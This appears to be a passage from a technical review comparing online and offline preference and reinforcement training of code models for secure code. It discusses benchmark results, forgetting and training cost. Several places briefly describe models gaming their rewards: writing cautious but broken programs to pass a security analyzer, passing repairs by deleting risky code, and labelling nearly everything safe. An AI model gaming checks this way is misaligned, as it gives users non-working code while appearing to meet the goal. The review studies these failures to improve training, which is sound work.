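| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX | 82.74 | 90.85 | 67.49 | 83.86 |

On the security benchmarks, each model gave its most likely answer. "Works" is the average functionality score, measured by unit tests on CWEval and by a language model's judgement on CyberSecEval. The last column averages the ESR over the two benchmarks.

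| Model and training | CyberSecEval: secure | Works | ESR | CWEval: secure | Works | ESR | Average ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B, none | 64.45 | 36.29 | 20.96 | 23.53 | 42.49 | 18.96 | 19.96 |
| CodeLlama-7B, ProSec | 77.00 | 13.91 | 9.64 | 15.96 | 27.39 | 13.56 | 11.60 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SafeCoder | 79.06 | 25.85 | 18.70 | 21.01 | 35.91 | 15.60 | 17.15 |
| CodeLlama-7B, SecCoderX | 73.56 | 38.64 | 25.81 | 24.37 | 44.87 | 18.07 | 21.94 |
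| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, none | 62.38 | 45.59 | 26.49 | 32.77 | 59.12 | 30.39 | 28.44 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, ProSec | 71.65 | 22.65 | 14.35 | 14.56 | 24.42 | 11.80 | 13.08 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, SafeCoder | 70.24 | 35.59 | 22.53 | 18.64 | 39.73 | 16.44 | 19.49 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, SecCoderX | 68.70 | 45.45 | 29.50 | 42.02 | 56.53 | 34.31 | 31.91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, none | 61.53 | 54.33 | 31.98 | 33.61 | 60.17 | 32.91 | 32.45 |
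| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, ProSec | 69.25 | 25.66 | 16.06 | 27.35 | 48.63 | 24.99 | 20.53 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SafeCoder | 67.93 | 39.38 | 24.34 | 19.49 | 41.31 | 15.96 | 20.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, SecCoderX | 69.40 | 56.53 | 37.32 | 38.66 | 56.09 | 34.31 | 35.82 |

SecCoderX raised the average ESR of all three models, while the two offline methods lowered it for all three. SecCoderX's gains are small, between 2.0 and 3.5 points. Wu and colleagues report a gain of "approximately 10%" because they measure it relative to the untrained model's score.

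CodeLlama's CWEval result is an exception. SecCoderX raised the number of secure programs from 28 to 29 out of 119 and the average functionality score by 2.4 points, yet the ESR fell from 18.96 to 18.07. This can happen when the secure and working programs overlap less than before. The drop amounts to about one task, so it may be chance, but the benchmark with real unit tests still shows no ESR gain for this model.

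SafeCoder's effect on general coding depended on the model. It raised CodeLlama's HumanEval+ pass@1 by 9 points and lowered the larger Qwen model's by 18. This may be because the ordinary instruction examples in SafeCoder's training data are better than the data CodeLlama had learned from but worse than Qwen's. But even CodeLlama's functionality score on CWEval fell by 6.6 points, so a higher HumanEval+ score doesn't guarantee working code on tasks that involve security.

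### Same pass@1, less variety

Suppose two models answer two problems ten times each. The first gets each problem right five times, while the second always solves one problem and never solves the other. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first has a pass@10 of 100% and the second only 50%.

CodeLlama also solved fewer distinct problems after ProSec training, although its programs passed at least as often. Its HumanEval+ scores are consistent with ten programs for each of 164 problems, with 426 programs passing before training and 426 after. The passing programs covered 94 problems before training and only 57 afterwards, so the average number of correct programs per solved problem rose from about 4.5 in ten to 7.5. On MBPP+, the number of problems solved at least once fell from 254 to 181 out of 378, while pass@1 rose by a point.

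The most likely explanation is that training made the model's answers to each problem more alike. If so, sampling at a higher temperature might recover some of the lost solutions, but Wu and colleagues used only one temperature on these benchmarks. The unchanged pass@1 may also hide some damage, because a model with less varied output makes fewer random errors when sampled at temperature 1, which should have raised the score.

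The loss of variety matters to a developer who generates ten programs and keeps one that passes the tests. It would also leave later online training with fewer secure, working rollouts to reinforce.

SecCoderX also reduced variety, but less. CodeLlama's pass@10 on MBPP+ fell by 4.5 points while its pass@1 rose by 4.6. The larger Qwen model solved three fewer HumanEval+ problems at pass@10, while its pass@1 rose by almost 3 points. ProSec, by contrast, lowered the same Qwen model's pass@1 by 20 points and its pass@10 by 15.

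### Why did ProSec look better in its own tests?

ProSec reports that its training slightly improved coding ability for most models. For CodeLlama, its results are compatible with SecCoderX's. ProSec reports that pass@1 on the Python part of HumanEval rose from 29.30% to 31.27%, and SecCoderX reports no change on the stricter version of the benchmark. The losses SecCoderX reports are in pass@10 and in functionality on security tasks, neither of which ProSec measured.

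The two sets of results conflict on the smaller Qwen model. Xu and colleagues report that its average on the multilingual HumanEval rose from 44.48% to 53.47%, while Wu and colleagues report a fall on HumanEval+ from 75.00% to 68.84%. The test setup probably explains part of the difference. In the ProSec tests, the untrained model solved between 50% and 60% of problems in C/C++, Java and JavaScript but only 10.61% in Python, where it scored 75.00% in the SecCoderX tests. Either the prompt or the step that extracts code from the answer must have failed on many Python problems. If it also failed on some problems in the other languages, ProSec's gains there could partly come from the model learning to format its answers in a way the test accepts.

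ProSec's data may explain the drop on security tasks. An analyzer checked that the preferred programs were secure, but no test checked that they worked. The protective pairs cover only ordinary tasks, so a model could learn to write cautious but broken programs for risky requests and still do well on general problems.

The larger Qwen model is a poor test of ProSec. Xu and colleagues had not released a ProSec version of it, so Wu and colleagues trained one on the data made for CodeLlama. That data loses its main advantage on Qwen because Qwen didn't generate the flawed programs or the fixes. The protective pairs also trained Qwen to prefer the ordinary answers of a much weaker coder, which may explain much of the 20-point drop on HumanEval+. The CodeLlama data doesn't explain the losses on security tasks, though, because CWEval functionality fell by 12 points for this model but by 35 for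 the smaller Qwen model, which Xu and colleagues had included in their own tests.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, the language model that judged whether CyberSecEval programs work, is another possible source of error. Wu and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and found the "vast majority" correct. They also argue that it ranks the methods much as CWEval's unit tests do, which is true for CodeLlama and the smaller Qwen model but not for the larger Qwen model. For that model, Gemini ranks SecCoderX above the untrained model and SafeCoder above ProSec, while the unit tests rank each pair in the opposite order.

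Gemini-2.5-Flash, the judge, also gave its own programs 95.14%, the highest score of any model, but it scored only 35.34% on CWEval. Its judgments may be biased towards its own code, or its CWEval answers may have failed for an unrelated reason such as formatting. In either case, SecCoderX's gain on CyberSecEval is less certain than the losses from the offline methods, which appear on both benchmarks.

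ProSec's security rates on CWEval match whole numbers of programs out of 94 for CodeLlama and 103 for the smaller Qwen model, rather than out of all 119 tasks, so the grading seems to have left out some answers. If those answers contained no usable code, counting them as failures would make ProSec's results even worse. If the test program mishandled them, the comparison is less fair than it appears.

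### How much did online sampling contribute?

The length and similarity terms in SecCoderX's reward, which keep rollouts close to the model's earlier code, could preserve coding ability whether or not the model keeps sampling new programs. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one part of the reward missing at a time, and the figures below average the two security benchmarks:

| Reward | Secure | Works | ESR |
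|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 47.57 | 57.25 | 32.45 |
| Full reward | 54.03 | 56.31 | 35.82 |
| Without the security term | 48.08 | 59.69 | 33.21 |
| Without the length term | 48.30 | 57.13 | 33.52 |
| Without the similarity term | 56.00 | 50.76 | 36.36 |
| Without the format term | 55.42 | 54.64 | 36.43 |

Removing the similarity term lowered functionality by 5.55 points, to well below the untrained model's level. That run still sampled every program from the current policy and kept the length limits, so online sampling alone did not preserve functionality.

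Yet the same change raised the ESR by 0.54 points. The reason is clearest on CWEval, where subtracting the ESR from the functionality score leaves the share that comes from insecure programs:

| CWEval | Functionality | From secure programs (ESR) | From insecure programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 56.09 | 34.31 | 21.78 |
| Without the similarity term | 47.04 | 37.03 | 10.01 |

Without the similarity term, the model wrote more code that was both secure and working, and the entire loss of working code came from programs that were insecure anyway. The ESR gives insecure programs no credit whether or not they work, but a developer who would have found and fixed the flaw is worse off with code that doesn't work. On CyberSecEval, the ESR fell by 1.64 points, so the average gain combines two opposite results. That gain could also be chance, because it is small and Wu and colleagues report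 no repeated runs.

PurpCode, another online system, did worse on the same benchmarks. Its 14-billion-parameter model had an average ESR of 31.98, slightly below the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen coder. Wu and colleagues did not test the model that PurpCode started from, so their results don't show how much training lowered its ESR, if at all. Still, an online method can produce a model with a high security rate (76.51% on CyberSecEval) but only a modest ESR.

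A developer could also use the similarity and length terms offline to score stored programs and keep only the pairs whose fix stays close to the original. Wu and colleagues did not try this, so it is unknown how much of SecCoderX's advantage depends on fresh samples.

### Does online training forget less?

Researchers have studied this more directly outside secure coding. Catastrophic forgetting is when a model gets worse at old tasks as it learns a new one. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much a model forgets under supervised training and under GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods, then tested it for forgetting on six other benchmarks, including HumanEval. GRPO's reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

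A method can appear to forget less because it learned less. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best old-task performance each method reached at a given level of new-task performance. With GRPO, old-task performance hardly changed as new-task performance rose, whereas with supervised training it fell with every gain on the new task. In maths, even a small gain from supervised training came with a large drop on old tasks.

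Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern with four Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one task and measured the average drop on the others, plus maths and two safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a much larger Llama model. Each cell shows the gain on the new task and then the drop on the others, in percentage points, and a negative drop means the other scores improved:

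| Model and training | Following instructions | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, supervised | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

GRPO differs from supervised training in several ways, which Chen and colleagues tested separately. Removing the drift penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. REINFORCE, an older online method that doesn't compare rollouts within a group, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. GRPO therefore most likely forgets little because it trains on fresh samples from the current policy.

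They also varied how often they refreshed the samples. Supervised training on correct answers from the starting model, which this report classes as offline with self-generated data, still caused substantial forgetting. When they sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the data, a semi-online method, the models matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the new task with mild or no forgetting. Most of the benefit therefore came without continuous sampling.

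### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a single measurement that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best was the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$ to the trained model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y\pi_0(y\mid x)\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

This drift penalty compares the starting model and the trained model in the opposite order from GRPO's, so it grows quickly when training makes the starting model's usual answers rare.

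The earlier example with three database programs shows why online training tends to keep this number low. Each policy below writes the parameterised query (B) 21.1% of the time, but they differ in how often they write the concatenated query (A, initially 70%) and the home-made escaping (C, initially 25%):

| Policy | A | C | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one DPO step on a pair of A and B | 40.0% | 38.9% | 0.21 |
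| After online updates | 51.5% | 27.4% | 0.12 |
| Closest possible | 58.1% | 20.8% | 0.10 |

The online policy stays nearly as close to the starting model as possible for the amount of secure code it produces, while the DPO policy moves almost twice as far for the same amount.

To test the idea thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network that labels handwritten digits. Its answer counts as correct if it is even when the digit is even, or odd when the digit is odd. Any even answer is correct for a picture of a 4, for example, so many different policies score perfectly. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and they measured how much of that ability it lost. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how much the weights changed. In the language models, where KL divergence and forgetting are harder to measure,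 it explained 71%.

Researchers worked out which correct labels would change a digit-recognition network's behavior least, then used those labels for supervised training. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network already trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's results. Offline training can therefore preserve old abilities if its examples stay close to what the model already does.

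Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with right-or-wrong rewards, that reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the starting model that always earns the reward. Suppose a model has only two secure ways to write a query, and it uses a `?` parameter 4% of the time and a named placeholder 1% of the time. The closest fully secure policy keeps that 4:1 ratio, so it uses `?` 80% of the time and named placeholders 20% of the time. A dataset of only named placeholders would push the model toward a style it rarely used, with no gain in security. The proof measures distance with the two models in the opposite order from the measure that best predicted forgetting, so it only partly supports the explanation.

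Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL divergence and forgetting doesn't always hold in their experiments. Their result with self-generated answers is also hard to reconcile with that link. In theory, the starting model's own correct answers are the closest possible training target to that model, yet models trained on them forgot a lot. One possible reason is that repeated training on a fixed sample makes those particular answers too likely. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the models then learned less of the new task.

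The paper's explanation uses a simulation in which a model's answers form two clusters, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training moved probability from the old cluster to the new answers, and the old cluster's overlap with its target fell by 0.12. Reinforcement learning shifted the new cluster into place and left the old one almost intact. With a single cluster, reinforcement learning instead lost slightly more than supervised training (0.70 against 0.64). The explanation therefore depends on language models behaving like the two-cluster case, which is plausible but not proven.

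### Does this apply to preference pairs?

These experiments mostly compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, so they are most relevant to SafeCoder and the supervised stage of DiSCo. Even there, they apply only loosely, because the old abilities in the forgetting studies were mostly unrelated to the new task, whereas training on secure programs also trains the model to program. That may be why supervised training on GPT-4o's programs improved the coding scores of the models trained on DiSCo, even though another model wrote them.

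Shenfeld and colleagues tested one preference method, a version of SimPO, on the science questions, and it caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. An online method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO, so learning from bad answers is not what prevents forgetting. But their SimPO run took its preferred answers from the supervised dataset and its rejected ones from an external model, which is closer to DiSCo's data than to ProSec's self-generated pairs. Neither study tested DPO.

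The rewards also differ. Both studies rewarded correct answers, not just the absence of a flaw. An empty program passes a security check, and if the starting model already writes empty programs occasionally, keeping the trained model close to it doesn't rule them out.

The semi-online result may be the most useful for secure code. A developer could rerun ProSec's pipeline before each pass through the data, so that the latest policy generates the flawed programs and their fixes. Chen and colleagues refreshed only correct answers, so this would also test whether adding rejected programs makes the model forget again.

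## What do comparisons show when more is held fixed?

In a fair test of online against offline training, the runs would differ only in when the model writes its training programs. They would have the same starting model, prompts, loss and judge (the analyzer, test or reward model that scores programs), and would score the same number of programs with the same amount of computing. SecCoderX's comparison with ProSec and SafeCoder changed several of these at once.

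### What would a fair test look like?

Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and can afford to score 400,000 programs, or eight per prompt in each of five passes. Three runs could spend that budget as follows:

| Run | When the model writes its programs |
|---|---|
| Offline | all 400,000 before training starts |
| Semi-online | 80,000 before each pass |
| Online | a few hundred before each update |

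The three runs generate, score and train on the same number of programs, so they use about the same amount of compute. If they also share a loss, any consistent difference must come from how recently the programs were generated. The developer should put equal effort into tuning each run, repeat it with different random seeds, and grade the results with tests that were not used in training.

The offline run uses the model's own code because outside code would add a second difference. In the user-lookup example, the model starts with the concatenated query (A) at 70%, the parameterised query (B) at 5% and the home-made escaping (C) at 25%. Suppose each of three training steps raises B's logit by 1 and lowers the logits of the rejected programs by 1 in total, shared according to how often each appears in the pairs:

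| Source of the pairs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data that contains only A and B | 2.7% | 77.9% | 19.4% |
| The model's own programs, sampled once | 6.4% | 84.1% | 9.5% |
| The model's own programs, sampled before every step | 8.4% | 84.3% | 7.3% |

Nearly all the improvement comes from training on the model's own programs, because the first sample already contains both mistakes. Refreshing the sample would matter more if training caused the model to make a mistake more often that it rarely made at the start.

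A brief search found no controlled comparison of online and offline preference training for secure code generation. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) compares supervised training with DPO on correct, secure and clean code, but both methods are offline. The best available evidence therefore comes from related tasks.

### How often do the responses need refreshing?

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the three-run design, but on mathematics and general instructions instead of code. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on its own responses and varied $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that writes those responses. Training is fully online at $s=1$ and offline at $s=\infty$, where the starting model writes every response. They also ran GRPO, but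 only online.

For mathematics, a program checked each final answer, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect solution to the same problem. For instructions, a reward model scored responses to 1,000 real user requests, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to a request. The first two columns below show the percentage of problems solved, and the last two show scores on chat benchmarks judged by another language model. A dash means there is no reported score for that setting.

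| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s=5$ | – | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| Online GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

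Offline DPO achieved between 44% and 56% of online DPO's improvement on each of the four benchmarks. So about half the benefit came without refreshing the preference data, a much smaller share than in the user-lookup example. Real models share weights between responses, and training probably brings out new mistakes that the example omits.

Refreshing every 100 updates ($s=100$) worked as well as refreshing after every update on mathematics, but it made training unstable on instructions. There were only 1,000 instruction prompts, and the model went through all of them in 32 updates, so it would have seen each one about three times between refreshes. A developer with few prompts therefore needs to refresh more often than one with many.

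Semi-online training can still involve many refreshes. The instruction runs lasted up to 1,500 updates, so $s=10$ allows up to 150 refreshes. Lanchantin and colleagues tested nothing between $s=100$ and no refreshing, so we can't tell from their results whether three or four rounds would be enough.

Part of the gap may also come from differences in the reference model rather than from fresher responses. In some settings, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced DPO's reference model whenever they refreshed the generator, so the policy could move further from the starting model. An offline run's loss always compares the policy with the starting model.

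The choice of loss mattered less than the refreshing did. Online DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other on both mathematics benchmarks in the table, and each scored higher on one of the chat benchmarks. This fits the earlier calculation that the two methods push the weights in similar directions when they learn from the same responses. The preferred solutions also kept most of their probability during the mathematics runs, and adding a supervised term to protect them did not help. Likelihood displacement therefore can't explain much of the difference in those runs.

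Results from training on mathematics and instructions suggest a way to combine security with working code. Training on instructions alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on mathematics first didn't prevent the loss, since later instruction training lowered the score to 33.3%. When every batch contained both kinds of prompt, the model scored 57.3% on Math500 and 57.1 on Arena-Hard, about as good as or better than training on either alone. If code behaves the same way, developers should mix functional and security tasks instead of adding a separate security stage at the end.

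### Vulnerability detection

*From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) compared supervised training, DPO, ORPO and GRPO on finding vulnerabilities rather than writing code. ORPO combines a supervised loss with a preference term and needs no reference model. The study used Qwen3-4B and a set of C and C++ functions, each paired with its patched version. The model explains its reasoning, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares that explanation with the public record of the vulnerability and its patch.

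An answer counts only if the model finds the right flaw in the vulnerable version and recognises that the patched version no longer has it. The second column shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | One attempt (%) | Eight attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.45 | 22.23 |
| Supervised | 14.95 | 34.62 |
| ORPO | 15.13 | 36.24 |
| DPO | 16.94 | 40.30 |
| GRPO, reward for the right cause | 18.77 | 42.43 |
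| GRPO, more detailed reward | 21.08 | 47.01 |

GRPO leads DPO by 1.8 points when its reward is the same verdict used to build DPO's pairs, which is whether the model found the right cause. GRPO's headline result of 21.08% is 4.1 points above DPO, but that run used a more detailed reward. It marked the type of flaw, its location and the explanation separately, using a marking guide that a language model had written for each sample.

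The starting models differed too. Li and colleagues found that DPO kept improving with more prior supervised training, up to five passes, while GRPO did worse after five passes than after three, apparently because the model had stopped trying varied lines of reasoning. Giving each method the starting model that suits it makes sense for building the best detector, but the result then compares two training pipelines, not just two ways of collecting responses. GRPO also took about 384 GPU-hours, 24 times the roughly 16 that the supervised and preference runs took together, and nobody tested DPO with that much computing.

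The choice of reward affected the results more than the choice between DPO and GRPO. When Li and colleagues rewarded the model for naming the right category of weakness, it learned to label nearly everything safe. MARCO, an earlier GRPO method that rewards a correct yes-or-no verdict, reached 11.52% on the same base model, less than supervised training did. A correct verdict can come from a lucky guess, and the reward then reinforces the faulty reasoning behind it.

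Detecting a flaw is a different task from avoiding one. Detecting the flaw in program C's home-made escaping requires knowing that SQLite gives the backslash no special meaning, but a model can avoid the flaw without that knowledge by always writing parameterised queries. Avoiding flaws can also be harder, because a detector is told to look for them, while a coding model has to account for security even when the request doesn't mention it. ProSec depends on this difference, since its models can often repair flaws they have just written.

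Judging is also easier in detection than in secure code generation, because the judge is given a description of the vulnerability and the programmer's fix for every function in the dataset. No such record exists for a program the policy has just generated, so a secure-coding reward has to detect the flaws without one. GRPO's advantage in detection may therefore be larger than it would be if a typical analyzer supplied the reward.

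### Repairing PowerShell scripts

*Lightweight Yet Secure* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers a task closer to writing secure code. Its system, PSSec, trains small models to find and fix problems in PowerShell scripts, which administrators use to manage Windows. The tool PSScriptAnalyzer flagged problems in public scripts, and GPT-4o wrote the repairs. The models first learned from 40,128 of these examples, then trained on their own answers with reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues report that this second stage improved the models further.

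This suggests that online training can help even after extensive supervised training, but it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the second stage also used 10,051 additional examples and a different objective. To separate these effects, a developer could use the same examples for more supervised training, or for DPO on pairs that the supervised model generated before the second stage began.

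A repair counts as successful when PSScriptAnalyzer reports no warnings or errors, so a repair can pass by deleting the risky part of a script, even if the script no longer does its job. The analyzer also checks style, such as whether command names use singular nouns, so some successful repairs have little to do with security.

### DPO against PPO on programming contests

In an older comparison, online training had its strongest result on code. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained CodeLlama-34B on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The trained model wrote 1,000 programs per problem, the public example tests narrowed these to ten, and the model got credit if any of the ten passed the hidden tests.

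| Training | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.2 |
| DPO on programs from the dataset | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2 |
| PPO | 22.4 |

DPO's result of zero is weak evidence about offline training in general, because the DPO and PPO runs differed in data source and loss as well as in how fresh the data was. DPO trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, while PPO learned from programs the model wrote itself. After one pass, the DPO model was writing meaningless fragments, which suggests that training had broken down.

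The iterative runs are more relevant because they used the model's own programs. On APPS, another programming benchmark, the researchers sampled five programs per problem and labeled them using tests. Iterative DPO still solved fewer introductory problems (34.2%) than supervised training (38.6%) or PPO (44.4%). When none of the five programs was correct, the researchers took the preferred program from the dataset. This must have happened often on hard problems, so the model may have learned to distinguish human code from its own rather than correct code from incorrect code.

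PPO also needed considerable tuning to work well. The first version, with a batch size of 64, solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems. Normalising the advantages raised this to 38.1%, larger batches then raised it to 42.3%, and a slowly updated reference model raised it to 44.4%. A comparison with only the first version would have made iterative DPO look almost twice as good as PPO. SRCode's plain PPO baseline did worse than supervised training, which could likewise be due as much to its settings as to its whole-program reward.

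Model size also mattered. The 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama solved slightly fewer APPS problems at every difficulty level when trained with PPO than with supervised training. Most published secure-coding experiments use models of about that size.

### The case for offline reinforcement learning

Offline training can use recorded test results instead of preference pairs. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, applied a method much like GRPO to CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems that records whether each one passed its tests. They formed groups of four stored solutions, with at least one correct and one incorrect, and computed advantages from the recorded results. Because the solutions and results already existed, training didn't require generating or running any programs.

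They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this way in under 30 hours on one A100 chip. The table shows pass@1, and the first three columns are levels of APPS+, a revised version of APPS:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Introductory | Interview | Competition | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.5 | 7.01 | 1.42 | 64.4 |
| Supervised | 9.21 | 11.30 | 1.38 | 63.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 7.72 | 12.14 | 2.67 | 64.0 |

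Learning from failed solutions helped most on competition problems, where it raised pass@10 from 8.22% to 11.54%, while supervised training lowered it to 6.29%. This is some evidence that offline training can preserve the variety that ProSec lost. Supervised training was better on introductory problems, and neither method improved the MBPP score.

*Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (Anand, Pachika and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six models. Training took between 35 minutes and 6 hours 23 minutes on a single A100. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model rose from 64% to 79% on MBPP after one pass through the data, but by the tenth pass its score had fallen to 0%. Five of the six models had lost most or all of their gain by the end of training.

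The user lookup shows how this can happen. Suppose a stored group contains only the parameterised query, with an advantage of +1, and the concatenated query, with −1. The training objective is then

$$\log p_B-\log p_A=z_B-z_A$$

so every step raises B's logit and lowers A's by the same amount, however rare A has already become. In online training, A would stop appearing among the rollouts and the pressure would fade. DPO's loss also fades, because its factor $\sigma(-m)$ shrinks as the two programs move apart. Plain offline reinforcement learning has no such brake. This fits what Anand and colleagues measured. The stored programs started out close to the models' own first choices, and performance collapsed as the incorrect ones became extremely unlikely.

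They suggest stopping early or bringing in new programs. In a small test, they trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 42% on MBPP, then switched to different human solutions to the same problems and reached 46%. But their main run with the same model and learning rate had reached 48% without new solutions, so the four-point gain could be due to chance.

Learning to answer in the expected form may also explain much of the largest improvements. The 0.5-billion-parameter model went from 0% to 48%, but the team's earlier paper reported 36.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B on MBPP before training. In the later paper's published examples, the untrained model repeats the question and then produces nonsense.

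Neither paper includes an online run or a reward for security. They show that offline training can work for code with little compute, but they don't show that it matches online training. They support using offline training for security on practical grounds, since a developer could scan a stored collection of code once with several slow tools and reuse the results in every later experiment.

### What does online training cost?

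Generating the programs is usually the largest source of extra compute in online training, because a model generates code one token at a time but can process all the tokens of a stored program at once. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H200 chips for training and another eight to generate responses. Semi-online training makes generation easier to organise, because separate machines can produce a whole round of programs in parallel without waiting for the latest weights. DPO needs less memory per prompt than GRPO because each update uses two responses instead of a full group.

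Scanning can be quick if the developer organises it well. If an analyzer takes ten seconds to start, scanning 1,280 programs one after another would take about three and a half hours, nearly all of it start-up time. PurpCode avoids these repeated start-ups by scanning programs in batches, and scanning takes at most about a tenth of the time for each update. Lighter tools may not need batching. The analyzers in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (2025) run in parallel and score a program in well under a second, though they measure general code quality rather than security.

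The work of running the code is harder to reduce. Each program needs a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage, and the libraries, files and services the code expects. When Zhang and colleagues inspected 1,200 real PowerShell scripts, only 50 ran without special modules, privileges or cloud accounts. Li and colleagues used a language model as the judge partly because reproducing a real vulnerability often requires a particular version of the software. An offline project does this work once per stored program, while an online project does it for every rollout.

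Dropping unhelpful prompts saves money but can hurt the result. Li and colleagues removed the detection tasks that the supervised model always got right or always got wrong, since GRPO learns nothing from a task when all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong. The score fell from 18.77% to 16.02%. A task that the model always fails at first can become useful as the model improves, so it is safer to reconsider which tasks to drop during training, as PurpCode does after each step.

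### When are a few semi-online rounds enough?

The best evidence for using only a few rounds comes from chat safety. Xu, Fu and colleagues started with a Llama-2 model that had supervised safety training. In each round, the latest model wrote new responses, a reward model labelled them, and the researchers used DPO to train the model on the labelled responses. With offline DPO on existing responses, 71.8% of answers were safe. The share was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, and two more rounds added almost nothing.

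After four rounds the model had become more cautious, but its helpfulness score was −2.96, slightly below the −2.62 of the model before any safety training. PPO from the same safety-trained model reached a helpfulness score of 4.47, with 99.6% of answers safe. For secure code, the equivalent of the four-round result would be a high security rate with many broken programs, so a developer should judge each round by the ESR or another measure that requires working code.

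A few rounds are most likely to be enough when the model already writes secure, working programs fairly often. Each round then produces many useful pairs, and most of the model's mistakes appear in the first samples. If only one program in a thousand is secure, the first round produces few pairs, and the developer has to supply repaired programs, as ProSec does. Continuous sampling would do little better at first, but the model could learn from each rare success without waiting for the next round.

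A large set of prompts also helps, because the model can train for longer before repeating one. If every test needs a sandbox or a person must review some verdicts, scoring everything between rounds is much easier than scoring during each update. The pause between rounds also lets the developer find a blind spot in the check, such as always passing home-made escaping, before training makes that mistake common.

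To decide whether to refresh the stored pairs, the developer can sample new programs from the latest model and compare their flaws with those in the pairs. If the same flaws keep appearing, the pairs still cover the problem, and more training on them may help. If new flaws have appeared, the pairs are out of date and need refreshing.
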